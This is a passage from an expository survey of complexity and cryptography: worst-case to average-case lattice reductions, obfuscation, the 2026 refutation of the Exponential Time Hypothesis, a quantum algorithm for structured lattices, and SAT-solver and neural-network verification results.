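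A random r makes all 22 new targets equally likely, whatever the original target. A solver that works on only 1% of targets therefore has a 1% chance of success on each attempt. The user can check any answer by raising g to that power, so solving a given instance takes about 100 attempts on average. The chance that the first 100 attempts all fail is 37%, and the chance that the first 1,000 all fail is about 1 in 23,000.

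This procedure, a random self-reduction, proves that for a fixed p and g, the discrete logarithm is about as hard on random targets as on the worst one. All the targets could still be easy, as they are when p − 1 has only small prime factors. Li, Ng and Purcell (2022) also point out in *A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-Based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* that nobody has shown the problem to be NP-hard, and that quantum algorithms can solve it efficiently.

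### Ajtai's reduction from arbitrary lattices

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai connected a random problem to the worst case of a different, much more general problem about lattices. A lattice consists of all the points reachable by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of some basis vectors. Its short vectors can be hard to spot when the basis vectors are long. For example, (47, 95) and (46, 93) generate every point in the plane with whole-number coordinates, including (1, 0). Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but the running time of the fastest known algorithms grows exponentially with the dimension n.

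The shortest vector problem is to find the length of the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice. Cryptographers use an approximate version, which allows the answer to be wrong by a factor of up to γ and gets easier as γ grows.

Ajtai's random problem, now called short integer solution, starts with a list of random vectors whose entries are remainders modulo some number q. The task is to combine them with small whole-number coefficients, not all zero, so that every entry of the result is divisible by q. For q = 7 and the vectors (1, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 2), one solution is to add the first two and subtract the third, which gives (0, 7).

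Suppose that someone has a solver for this random problem and wants short vectors in an arbitrary lattice. In later, simpler versions of Ajtai's proof, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw many random points of the lattice, spread over a wide region.
2. Write each point in terms of the basis and reduce its coefficients modulo q. If the region is wide enough, the remainders are nearly uniform, whatever the lattice.
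3. Give the remainders to the solver, which finds a small combination that is zero modulo q.
4. Apply the same combination to the original points and divide the result by q. The outcome is still a lattice point, and it is shorter than the points drawn.

For example, let the lattice be all whole-number points in the plane, with q = 7, and draw (8, 4), (3, 12) and (4, −5). Their remainders are the three vectors above, so the solver returns "add, add, subtract". Combining the original points this way gives (7, 21), and dividing by 7 gives (1, 3). The original points had lengths between 6 and 13, whereas the new point has length 3.2.

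Repeating the procedure gives shorter and shorter points, until they are so close together that their remainders no longer look random. By then their length is at most a fixed power of n times the shortest possible. The solver is given only random problems, so if it succeeds on those, the procedure finds short points in whichever lattice they were made from.

Ajtai used this result to build a hash function, which compresses a long string of bits into a short one. The function's key is the list of random vectors. To hash a string, the function adds the vectors at the positions where the string has a 1 and reduces the sum modulo q. If two different strings give the same output, subtracting one from the other gives a combination with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 that solves the random problem. Anyone who can find such pairs for random keys can therefore approximate the shortest vector in every lattice.

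### Regev's reduction for learning with errors

Ajtai's hash function can be used to build secret-key encryption. Oded Regev introduced the learning with errors problem in 2005 as a basis for public-key encryption. Its input is a list of linear equations modulo q in n unknowns, with random coefficients and a small random error added to each right-hand side. The task is to recover the unknowns or, in another version, to distinguish the right-hand sides from random numbers.

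Suppose q is 17 and the secret is (3, 5). Without errors, the equation with coefficients (2, 7) has the answer 7, and the one with coefficients (11, 4) has the answer 2. If errors of +1 and −1 change these answers to 8 and 1, Gaussian elimination gives (9, 1), which is far from the secret.

The public key is a list of such equations. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds together a random selection of them and, if the bit is 1, also adds about q/2 to the answer. The receiver, who knows the secret, computes the correct answer and subtracts it from the sender's. The result is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close to q/2 if it is 1.

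Regev proved that solving random instances of this problem would make it possible to approximate shortest vectors in every lattice. His proof uses a second lattice, called the dual. The dot product of a point from each lattice, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results, is always a whole number. Suppose x is close to an unknown dual point w, and let v be a random point of the original lattice. The dot product of v and x is then close to the dot product of v and w, which is a whole number. Modulo q, this gives a noisy equation with coefficients from v and secret w, so a solver for learning with errors can find w. In a second step, a quantum computer uses the ability to find w to produce shorter random points v, and the two steps alternate.

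Because the second step is quantum, a fast solver for learning with errors would yield only a quantum algorithm for lattices, even if the solver ran on an ordinary computer. In 2009 Chris Peikert found a reduction without the quantum step, but its main version needs q to grow exponentially with n. *Classical Hardness of Learning with Errors* (Brakerski, Langlois and colleagues, 2013) removed that requirement, but its reduction turns a solver for n unknowns into one for lattices of dimension only √n. With 1,000 unknowns, and ignoring constants, the guarantee covers lattices of dimension about 32. These are easy, since Bi and colleagues note that a standard method, the LLL algorithm, works well in dimensions below 50.

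Regev's quantum reduction keeps the full dimension, but it also gives little guidance on particular key sizes. *Lattice Problems Beyond Polynomial Time* (Aggarwal, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough estimate of 2^(0.29n/(2k+1)) steps for approximating shortest vectors in dimension n to within a factor of n^k. Regev's theorem has k = 1.5, so for n = 500 the estimate is about 80 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can manage. Designers therefore choose key sizes by simulating the best known attacks on the scheme itself. The reductions are more useful as evidence that random keys have no systematic weakness of the kind that Shamir found. Even that assurance is narrower for schemes that use structured lattices to save space, because their reductions usually start from structured lattices too. Anthropic's November 2026 quantum attack affects some of these schemes.

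### The gap below NP-hardness

The reductions behind lattice cryptography lose a large approximation factor, so its security does not rest on the NP-hardness of the exact shortest vector problem. The table compares the factors that Aggarwal and colleagues report with the ranges where NP-hardness is known or unlikely, and with the worst-case guarantee of the LLL algorithm. The figures for n = 500 leave out constants and, in the three cryptographic rows, logarithmic factors.

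| Approximation factor γ | For n = 500 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Any constant | Same constant | NP-hard, using randomized reductions |
| √(n/log n) | 9 | NP-hardness would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level |
| √n | 22 | NP-hardness would collapse it to its first level |
| n | 500 | Hardness gives secure hash functions |
| n^1.5 | 11,000 | Hardness for quantum computers gives public-key encryption |
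| n² | 250,000 | Hardness for ordinary computers gives public-key encryption |
| 2^((n−1)/2) | 10^75 | LLL succeeds in polynomial time |

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of classes of problems, each containing the one before. Its first level contains NP, whose questions have the form "is there an x such that…", and coNP, whose questions have the form "is it true for every x that…". The second level allows one alternation between these two forms, such as "is there a move that wins against every reply?", and each further level allows one more. The hierarchy collapses if alternations beyond some level add no new problems. Most theorists believe it does not collapse.

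Lattice problems with large approximation factors are unlikely to be NP-hard because both their "yes" and their "no" answers have proofs that are easy to check. Oded Goldreich and Shafi Goldwasser devised an interactive proof that a point t is far from every lattice point. A verifier secretly flips a coin to choose between a random lattice point and a random lattice point shifted by t. The verifier then adds random noise, shows the result to a prover, and asks which way the coin fell. If t is far from the lattice, the two sets of possible results don't overlap, so a prover with unlimited computing power always answers correctly. If t is close, the sets overlap and the prover sometimes has to guess, so repeated rounds expose a false claim. The same method works for the shortest vector problem.

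Aggarwal and colleagues showed that the approximation factors needed for cryptography become about √n times smaller if the reduction may take 2^(εn) steps, where ε is any positive constant. Secure hash functions then only require the lattice problem to be hard to approximate within a factor of about √n. But the problem must also withstand attacks that run for exponential time, and at that factor it is still unlikely to be NP-hard.

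### Why NP-complete problems resist this approach

In 1993, Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow found a more general obstacle to non-adaptive reductions, in which all queries to the average-case solver are fixed before any are answered. Suppose such a reduction could decide whether any given formula is satisfiable using ten queries about some NP problem, with each query uniformly random on its own. They showed that unsatisfiable formulas would then have short interactive proofs.

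In the proof, a verifier runs the reduction 15,000 times on the formula and sends all the questions to a prover. The questions concern an NP problem, so every correct "yes" has a certificate, which the prover must provide. A dishonest prover can therefore lie only by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes".

The verifier also knows in advance what share of random questions have the answer "yes", say 40%. Across the 15,000 runs, each of the ten questions should therefore get about 6,000 "yes" answers, give or take 60. To pass off a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable, the prover has to lie at least once in every run, so at least one of the ten questions must receive 1,500 or more lies. That leaves the question with at most about 4,500 "yes" answers, and the verifier notices the shortfall.

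If satisfiability had such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Bogdanov and Trevisan's 2003 theorem extends this to every non-adaptive reduction, even one whose questions depend on the formula. When they do, the expected share of "yes" answers varies from one formula to another, so the verifier first has to estimate it with a separate protocol. This protocol hides the real questions among others so that the prover can't tell where it could lie without being caught. Other theorems imply that the same obstacle applies to one-way functions.

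The barrier does not rule out two kinds of reduction. The first is adaptive reductions, which use earlier answers to choose later questions. Ajtai's reduction is adaptive, but for the separate reason given above, its worst-case problem is unlikely to be NP-hard. The second is reductions that examine the solver's code instead of only asking it questions. Holenstein and Künzler describe a partial success of this kind by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma. If satisfiability is hard in the worst case, then for every fast algorithm that tries to solve it, their method gives a distribution of formulas on which that algorithm often fails. The distribution depends on the algorithm, whereas a cryptographic system needs one distribution that defeats every attacker.

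### Obfuscating programs

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but its code is hard to understand. The strongest definition of obfuscation, virtual black-box security, requires the new code to reveal nothing that a user could not learn by running the program. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Researchers got around this proof by weakening the goal.

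The counterexample uses two random strings, α and β, of perhaps 128 bits each. Program C outputs β when its input is α, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Anyone who has the code of both, however well disguised, can give C's code to D and get 1. If someone replaces C with a program that always outputs 0, D outputs 0. A user who can only run the two programs would have to guess α to notice the replacement, and even 10^18 guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10^(−21). The full proof combines C and D into a single program and deals with limits on input size.

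These programs are contrived, and strong obfuscation may still be possible for some useful kinds of program. Under cryptographic assumptions, researchers have achieved it for some simple ones, such as password checkers. For general programs, Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no fast algorithm should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1.

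Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai achieved the weaker goal in 2021 under four assumptions that other cryptographers had already studied. One is that learning with errors is hard, and another concerns pseudorandom generators like those used to prove the lower bounds for neural networks. All four concern random instances and must hold even against attacks that take somewhat longer than polynomial time. A quantum computer would break the one that involves a relative of the discrete logarithm problem.

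The weaker definition does not guarantee that obfuscation hides every secret. Obfuscation hides a secret if some equivalent program of the same size does not contain it, because the two programs look the same once obfuscated. If every equivalent program exposes the secret, as with C and D, the definition gives no protection. The 2021 construction runs in polynomial time but is still far too slow for ordinary software.

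## Hardness assumptions weakened or refuted in 2026

Most lower bounds in complexity theory rest on at least one unproved assumption, and the obfuscation scheme of 2021 rests on four. In October 2026, AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from which researchers had derived hundreds of lower bounds. In November, another AI system found a quantum algorithm that weakens the case for structured lattices, the basis of encryption that most web browsers now support. Both discoveries concern enormous inputs, and neither provides a faster way to solve a problem of practical size.

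### How the hypothesis produced lower bounds

If P and NP differ, satisfiability has no polynomial-time algorithm, but some algorithm could still solve it in 2^(√n) steps. For 10,000 variables, that would be 2^100 steps instead of 2^10,000. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a hypothesis that rules this out. It states that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3SAT formula with n variables in O(2^(εn)) time. If the hypothesis is true, better algorithms could reduce the constant in front of n, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to n.

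Reductions extended this claim to other problems. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, gives two examples. To look for a vertex cover of at most k points, an algorithm can repeatedly take a link that no chosen point touches and try choosing each of its ends, stopping after k choices. This creates at most 2^k branches. To look for a clique of k points among n, an algorithm can check every set of k points, of which there are fewer than n^k. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm could replace the k in either exponent with a slower-growing function, such as √k. Researchers therefore had good reason to stop looking for such algorithms.

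These arguments had to work for formulas with many clauses. A 3SAT formula with n variables can have more than n³ clauses, and the output of a reduction usually grows with the number of clauses. For any constant η > 0, sparsification splits such a formula into at most 2^(ηn) formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n, so that the original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. If η is smaller than ε, a subexponential algorithm could solve all of these formulas in less than 2^(εn) steps, which would contradict the hypothesis.

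The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was a stronger version that concerned longer clauses. It implied that, as the permitted clause length grows, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2^n settings. Theorists used it to derive lower bounds even for problems with polynomial-time algorithms. One such problem is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of n letters, and Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that under SETH no algorithm achieves n^1.99.

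### The refutation

OpenAI published an algorithm that refutes both hypotheses on October 26, 2026, and Anthropic published another the next day. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens (short units of text) with no human input. For every fixed clause length, the algorithms count the satisfying settings of a formula in time

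2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

Since log log n grows more slowly than √(log n), the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. The running time is still far above any polynomial, so the result has no bearing on whether P equals NP.

The improvement grows extremely slowly. The table uses base-2 logarithms and sets the hidden constant to 1, which makes the algorithms look far better than they are.

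| Variables n | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 100% |
| 2^64, about 2 × 10^19 | 75% |
| 2^256, about 10^77 | 50% |
| 2^1,024 | 31% |
| 2^4,096 | 19% |
| 2^65,536 | 6% |

Even with this constant, the formula gives no saving over trying every setting at 65,536 variables, and halving the exponent takes about 10^77 variables.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) attributes the slow improvement to how the method works. Anthropic's algorithm turns the counting problem into one large sum over a network of K points, all linked to each other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each point has a table with a number for every combination of strings on its links. The task is to multiply the K numbers for each possible choice of strings, then add the products. Doing this directly takes about 2^S steps, where S is the total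 number of bits.

The algorithm rewrites parts of this sum as a combination of sums that are easier to compute, some with minus signs. It then merges groups of points and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level squares the number of points in the network but divides the exponent by only about √2. Beating the best older methods on general 3SAT formulas requires reducing the exponent to roughly S/10,000. That takes about 27 levels, which raises the number of points to the power of about 134 million.

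### Crossover points

The running-time formula does not give the input size at which the new algorithms beat the old ones. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithms stop being exhaustive search. The version that achieves the announced running time tries every setting of the variables on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Another version, in the main text of OpenAI's paper, does so for all inputs with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables.

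Majdoddin compared Anthropic's algorithm with the best earlier methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the published version becomes faster only beyond a crossover point of 2^33858 clauses. Majdoddin reduced this to about 2^420 (10^126) by choosing the group sizes better, replacing brute force at the lowest level and counting the bits exactly. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. For general 3SAT formulas, the estimated crossover point fell from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). The true crossover points may be higher because these calculations use only the main term of the running time.

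More tuning of this kind cannot make the method practical. Majdoddin proved that algorithms using the same grid pattern as Anthropic's, whatever their constants, cannot gain on general 3SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables when judged by the same main term. OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class, but its crossover point stays near 2^370,000 even with unproven improvements that Majdoddin considers justified.

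The refutation therefore removed the support for many lower bounds but did not weaken the bounds themselves, since the typical 3SAT formula is as hard as it was in September 2026. The old reductions from 3SAT don't supply faster algorithms for other problems either, because they turn algorithms for those problems into algorithms for 3SAT.

Some problems got asymptotically faster algorithms. Majdoddin notes that the same method counts, for every j, how many variable settings satisfy exactly j clauses. This refutes a separate hypothesis about finding the setting that satisfies the most clauses in a formula with relatively few clauses. For that task, the method becomes the faster option only at about 2^1016 clauses.

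### An older hypothesis as a replacement

Brunner and colleagues argue that a weaker assumption preserves much of the research that a *WIRED* headline suggested the refutation had made irrelevant. This assumption is the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It states that, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in O(2^(L^(1−ε))) time. Brunner and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to the same statement about 3SAT, with the number of variables n replacing L.

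To refute this older hypothesis, an algorithm would have to reduce the power of n in the exponent, for example to n^0.99. The 2026 algorithms fall far short of that saving as n grows. At 2^1,024 variables, n^0.99 is less than 0.1% of n, whereas the formula for the 2026 algorithms gives 31% of n.

Existing reductions still work with this assumption. Suppose a reduction turns a 3SAT formula of size s, counting variables and clauses, into an instance of size s^b of another problem. An algorithm that solved that problem in 2^(L^(1/b−ε)) steps on inputs of size L would solve the formula in about 2^(s^(1−bε)) steps, which would contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis. In planar 3SAT, for instance, the variables and clauses must form a network that can be drawn without crossing links. The usual reduction replaces each crossing with a small group of clauses, which can square the size of the formula,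 so b is 2.

| Problem | Ruled out under the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Ruled out under the Satisfiability Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Planar 3SAT | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) for every ε > 0 |

o(√n) means any function that grows more slowly than √n. The loss is small in this case, since with a million variables and ε = 0.01 the exponent is 871 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. Brunner and colleagues list similar replacements for vertex cover, colouring a network with three colours, and finding the shortest tour through points in space.

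Lower bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent no longer follow when the Satisfiability Hypothesis replaces the Exponential Time Hypothesis. One example is the bound for k × k clique, where the points of a network form a grid with k rows and k columns, and the task is to find a clique with one point from each row. Trying every choice takes k^k, or 2^(k log k), steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis ruled out any algorithm with an exponent smaller than a constant times k log k. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules out only exponents such as k^0.99, so an algorithm that takes 2^k steps might exist. For k = 100, such an algorithm would reduce the number of steps from 10^200 to about 10^30.

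Szeider has proposed assuming that the old bound for k × k clique holds, since the new algorithms are not known to break it. This would restore several other bounds through reductions, but it is a direct conjecture about one problem and has a shorter history. Molter instead uses the standard assumption that no algorithm finds a clique of k points among n in time F(k) × n^c, for any computable function F and constant c. From this Molter proved seven lower bounds, six of which have the same exponent as the old ones. All seven exclude only algorithms for which one can compute how large the input must be before a given saving appears.

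The lower bound for edit distance can rest on a different assumption. Backurs and Indyk's proof turns a fast algorithm for edit distance into one that decides the satisfiability of formulas with clauses of any length in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a power of the number of clauses. Brunner and colleagues note that the hypothesis that no such algorithm exists remains open. The 2026 algorithms do not refute it, because their exponent also grows with the clause length. In Anthropic's algorithm, it grows with the square of that length, so the advantage disappears for long clauses.

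The Satisfiability Hypothesis may also be refuted. Majdoddin found some evidence that current methods cannot refute it. For one restricted class of algorithms, with two balanced merging steps, the exponent cannot shrink fast enough to do so. As with planted clique, other methods might still succeed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stood for 27 years before it was refuted, so a long record of failed attempts is not conclusive evidence that a hypothesis is true. Brunner and colleagues have listed weaker hypotheses to use if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is refuted.

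### A quantum algorithm for structured lattices

Cryptographers had a related worry about lattices. The learning with errors problem needs a large table of random coefficients, which makes keys large and calculations slow. Structured versions generate much of the table from short lists. For example, the list (3, 1, 4, 2) can generate a block of four rows. Each new row shifts the previous row one place to the right and moves its last number to the front with the sign reversed, giving (−2, 3, 1, 4), (−4, −2, 3, 1) and (−1, −4, −2, 3).

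The length of each list is the degree n, and the number of blocks in each row of the table is the rank k. The structure disappears when n is 1. The problem is called Ring-LWE when k is 1 and Module-LWE more generally. The smallest version of ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on encryption keys, has n = 256 and k = 2. Its table has four blocks, so 1,024 random numbers determine all 262,144 entries. ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, has a similar structure. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, notes that the most practical attacks on such lattices ignore this structure.

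On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits the structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, reviewed it. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm solves certain problems on structured lattices, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in time

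n^(poly(k) log n),

where poly(k) is a polynomial in the rank. When k is fixed, the running time is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. Doubling n from 256 to 512 raises (log₂ n)² from 64 to 81, so the exponent of 2 in the running time grows by about 27%. Under the best earlier attacks it roughly doubles.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by increasing k, not the degree n, which stays at 256. The exponent in the new algorithm's operation count includes k, so each increase makes the attack require much more computation. The hidden factors are also enormous. For n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, which would be alarming if it were the actual number of operations. But CIRG estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of the two standards would require far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. The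 best earlier attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. Ryan adds that the modulus and the size of the errors strongly affect whether an attack works.

### Guarantees based on structured lattices

The algorithm does more damage to the theory behind these schemes. Their reductions resemble Regev's but start from structured lattices, so they support security only if problems on those lattices are hard in the worst case. For large degrees and small ranks, a quantum computer can now solve some of the random problems in quasi-polynomial time. Where a reduction applies to one of these problems, it turns the solver into an algorithm for the worst case too.

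ML-KEM and ML-DSA scale by increasing the rank while keeping the degree fixed. The new algorithm has no comparable advantage in that case, so the old argument still has some force. But the designers of both schemes relied on the belief that the structure saves space without substantially helping a quantum attacker, and the result contradicts that belief.

Shortly before the paper appeared, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He expects cryptographers to fall back on unstructured lattices despite their larger keys. In 2022 he had asked why the standards accepted the risk of structure, and no answer fully satisfied him. His conclusion is right for growing degrees at small fixed ranks, but it doesn't extend to n = 256. Aaronson calls the attack impractical, though he warns that constants can often be improved.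 CIRG also expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will reduce the computation needed to break real systems.

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that three companion papers from the same research strengthen confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic also told CIRG that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence for their security. Meanwhile, other researchers had used OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis to build slightly subexponential, non-quantum attacks on structured lattices.

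CIRG recommends continuing to move to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It advises users to choose the highest security level their application can support and to combine schemes that rely on different mathematics. The US standards agency, NIST, has already chosen a backup called HQC that does not use lattices. CIRG also asks AI companies to disclose which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each, since a failed attack is weak evidence of security if nobody knows how hard the attacker tried.

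## What solvers and measurements show on real inputs

Engineers have long solved very large satisfiability formulas, even though the problem is NP-complete. Chip designers, for example, check that two circuits always agree by writing a formula that is satisfiable only if some input makes the circuits' outputs differ. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware verification, software analysis and planning, often with millions of variables and clauses. Researchers have gathered similar evidence on proving that neural networks behave correctly and on protecting them from small malicious changes to their inputs.

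### Huge formulas that solvers handle and small ones that defeat them

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses a variable's value, derives every value that this forces, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not A or C", "not B or D" and "not C or not D". Setting A and B to true forces C and D to be true, which violates the third clause. The solver learns "not A or not B", which eliminates a quarter of all possible settings, however many other variables there are.

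At the 2025 SAT Competition, solvers had 5,000 seconds for each of 400 formulas. Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025) report in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* that the best sequential solver, which runs on one processor core, solved 327, or 82%. An answer of "unsatisfiable" counted only if the solver supplied a proof that a separate program could check.

The 2026 results suggest that the remaining formulas are much harder. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), an account by one of the competing teams, the best sequential solver finished 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. The best solver on 32 cores finished 300 within 1,000 seconds, and the only qualified entrant on 800 cores finished 301 within 200 seconds. The 800-core entrant had five times as much computation available as the 32-core solver and finished one more formula, although its shorter limit also left less time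 for work that cores cannot share. The organizers planned to use 300 to 600 problems, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, so the best sequential solver finished between 46% and 92% of them.

Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) note in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* that many formulas built from mathematical puzzles are far smaller than industrial ones but often very hard to solve. Random formulas from then-recent competitions were too hard for CDCL solvers, so the team used ones from 2007 and 2009 that a leading solver could finish within five minutes.

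The pigeonhole puzzle is whether 41 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are 40 holes. Written as a formula, it has only 1,640 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 32,841 clauses. When a CDCL solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, its steps amount to a resolution proof, the type of proof to which the lower bounds for random 3SAT apply. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for the pigeonhole puzzle grow exponentially with the number of holes, so a solver that relies on CDCL alone needs exponentially many steps even if it guesses well. Exploiting symmetry can help, because swapping two pigeons leaves the formula unchanged. The 2026 sequential winner combined a CDCL solver with Satsuma, a tool that does this.

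### Why industrial formulas are easy

Since size is a poor guide to difficulty, researchers looked for structure that industrial formulas have and hard ones lack. One proposal is a backdoor, a small set of variables that, once set correctly, lets simple forced deductions settle all the others. With a backdoor of 20 variables, a solver has only about a million settings to try, even if the formula has a million variables.

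Earlier experiments had found backdoors containing around 1% of the variables in many satisfiable industrial formulas. In a formula with a million variables, that is 10,000 variables, and no solver can try all 2^10,000 settings of them. Zulkoski and colleagues also measured a type of backdoor that accounts for clause learning and restarts. The smallest ones they could find averaged 35% of the variables in industrial formulas and 64% in random ones.

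Treewidth has a similar problem. It is defined on a network that links two variables if they share a clause, and it measures how far that network is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. Some algorithms take exponential time only in the treewidth, so they can solve a large formula quickly if its treewidth is small. But in industrial formulas, the team's upper bounds on treewidth averaged 32% of the number of variables, or 3,200 for a formula with 10,000 variables. Singh and colleagues likewise observe that real formulas typically have large widths but that CDCL solvers solve them easily anyway.

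A third idea is that industrial formulas consist of loosely connected communities, which a solver can handle almost separately. Modularity measures this separation and approaches 1 when the communities have few links between them. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found high modularity in industrial formulas and very low modularity in random ones. Zulkoski and colleagues measured averages of 0.75 for industrial formulas and 0.14 for random ones.

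However, a highly modular formula can still be hard. A hundred copies of a hard formula, with no variables in common, have a modularity of at least 0.99 and are as hard as the original. Mull, Fremont and Seshia (2016), in *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure*, proved that satisfiability remains NP-hard for formulas with good community structure. They also showed that random formulas designed to resemble industrial ones very probably require exponentially long resolution proofs when they have a few well-separated communities.

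Zulkoski and colleagues tested the proposals on about 7,000 formulas by using each kind of structure to predict the logarithm of the solving time. The table gives the share of the variation that each model accounts for. Every model also includes the numbers of variables and clauses. The last column covers formulas from SAGE, a program that searches software for bugs.

| Structure added to formula size | Industrial | Puzzles | SAGE |
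|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 4% | 84% |
| Communities | 6% | 22% | 86% |
| Backdoors with learning and restarts | 14% | 26% | 87% |
| Treewidth | 5% | 7% | 91% |

Size alone accounts for most of the high SAGE figures. For industrial formulas, the best combination of features reached only 29%. That result covers just 420 of the 1,238 industrial formulas, because the team could not measure backdoors in the rest within its time and memory limits. Communities therefore help to distinguish industrial formulas from random ones, but they are almost useless for predicting which industrial formulas will be slow to solve.

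Singh and colleagues propose a newer explanation, the proofdoor, which divides an unsatisfiable formula into a sequence of chunks. After each chunk, the solver needs to keep only a short summary of what it has learned, written as new clauses. If the chunks are narrow, the summaries are short, and each summary clause depends on only a few clauses from the previous summary, the formula has a resolution proof of polynomial length.

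They proved that this condition holds for formulas asserting that a + b can differ from b + a in floating-point arithmetic, even though these formulas have large width overall. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows why a short proof exists. But it covers only some formulas from circuit verification, and it assumes an idealized solver that makes the right guesses. A bad division into chunks can force exponentially long summaries for an arithmetic formula that has a short proof under another division. Nobody has explained why real solvers so often find short proofs.

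### Checking neural networks

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A typical property is that no input within a given range pushes the output above a given level. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) counts this among several worst-case results that do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

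A network can represent a 3SAT formula with one input per variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true. For the clause "A or B or not C", a node computes ReLU(c − a − b), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. A few more nodes detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, and the property rules those out. The network can then reach its top score exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so anyone who could quickly check the property could quickly solve 3SAT.

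Verification programs usually begin by calculating bounds. Suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the simplest bound is y ≤ 2, which is too weak. The program then considers x ≥ 0 and x < 0 separately. In each case one term is 0 and the other is at most 1, so y is at most 1, which completes the proof. With n nodes whose inputs could be positive or negative, there can be 2^n cases, and verifiers succeed by finding bounds tight enough to avoid most of them.

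Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. A program settles a question by proving that a given property holds or finding an input that violates it. Almost a third of the questions concerned tiny sentence classifiers, and without them, the winner settled 91%. The table shows the winner's results on some of the benchmarks, using a machine with one graphics processor.

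| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
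| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

The competition also included 100 networks built from random 3SAT formulas, much as in the hardness proof. Four programs settled all of them, but the formulas had at most 100 variables.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty here too. The winner had a perfect score on the largest network, among others, but failed on 77 of 200 questions about vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use more complicated functions than ReLU, which makes tight bounds harder to find. The questions also differ in scope, and some of those for VGG-16 let only one pixel of one image vary. For the traffic-sign networks, the programs found violations in all 36 questions they settled and proved no properties.

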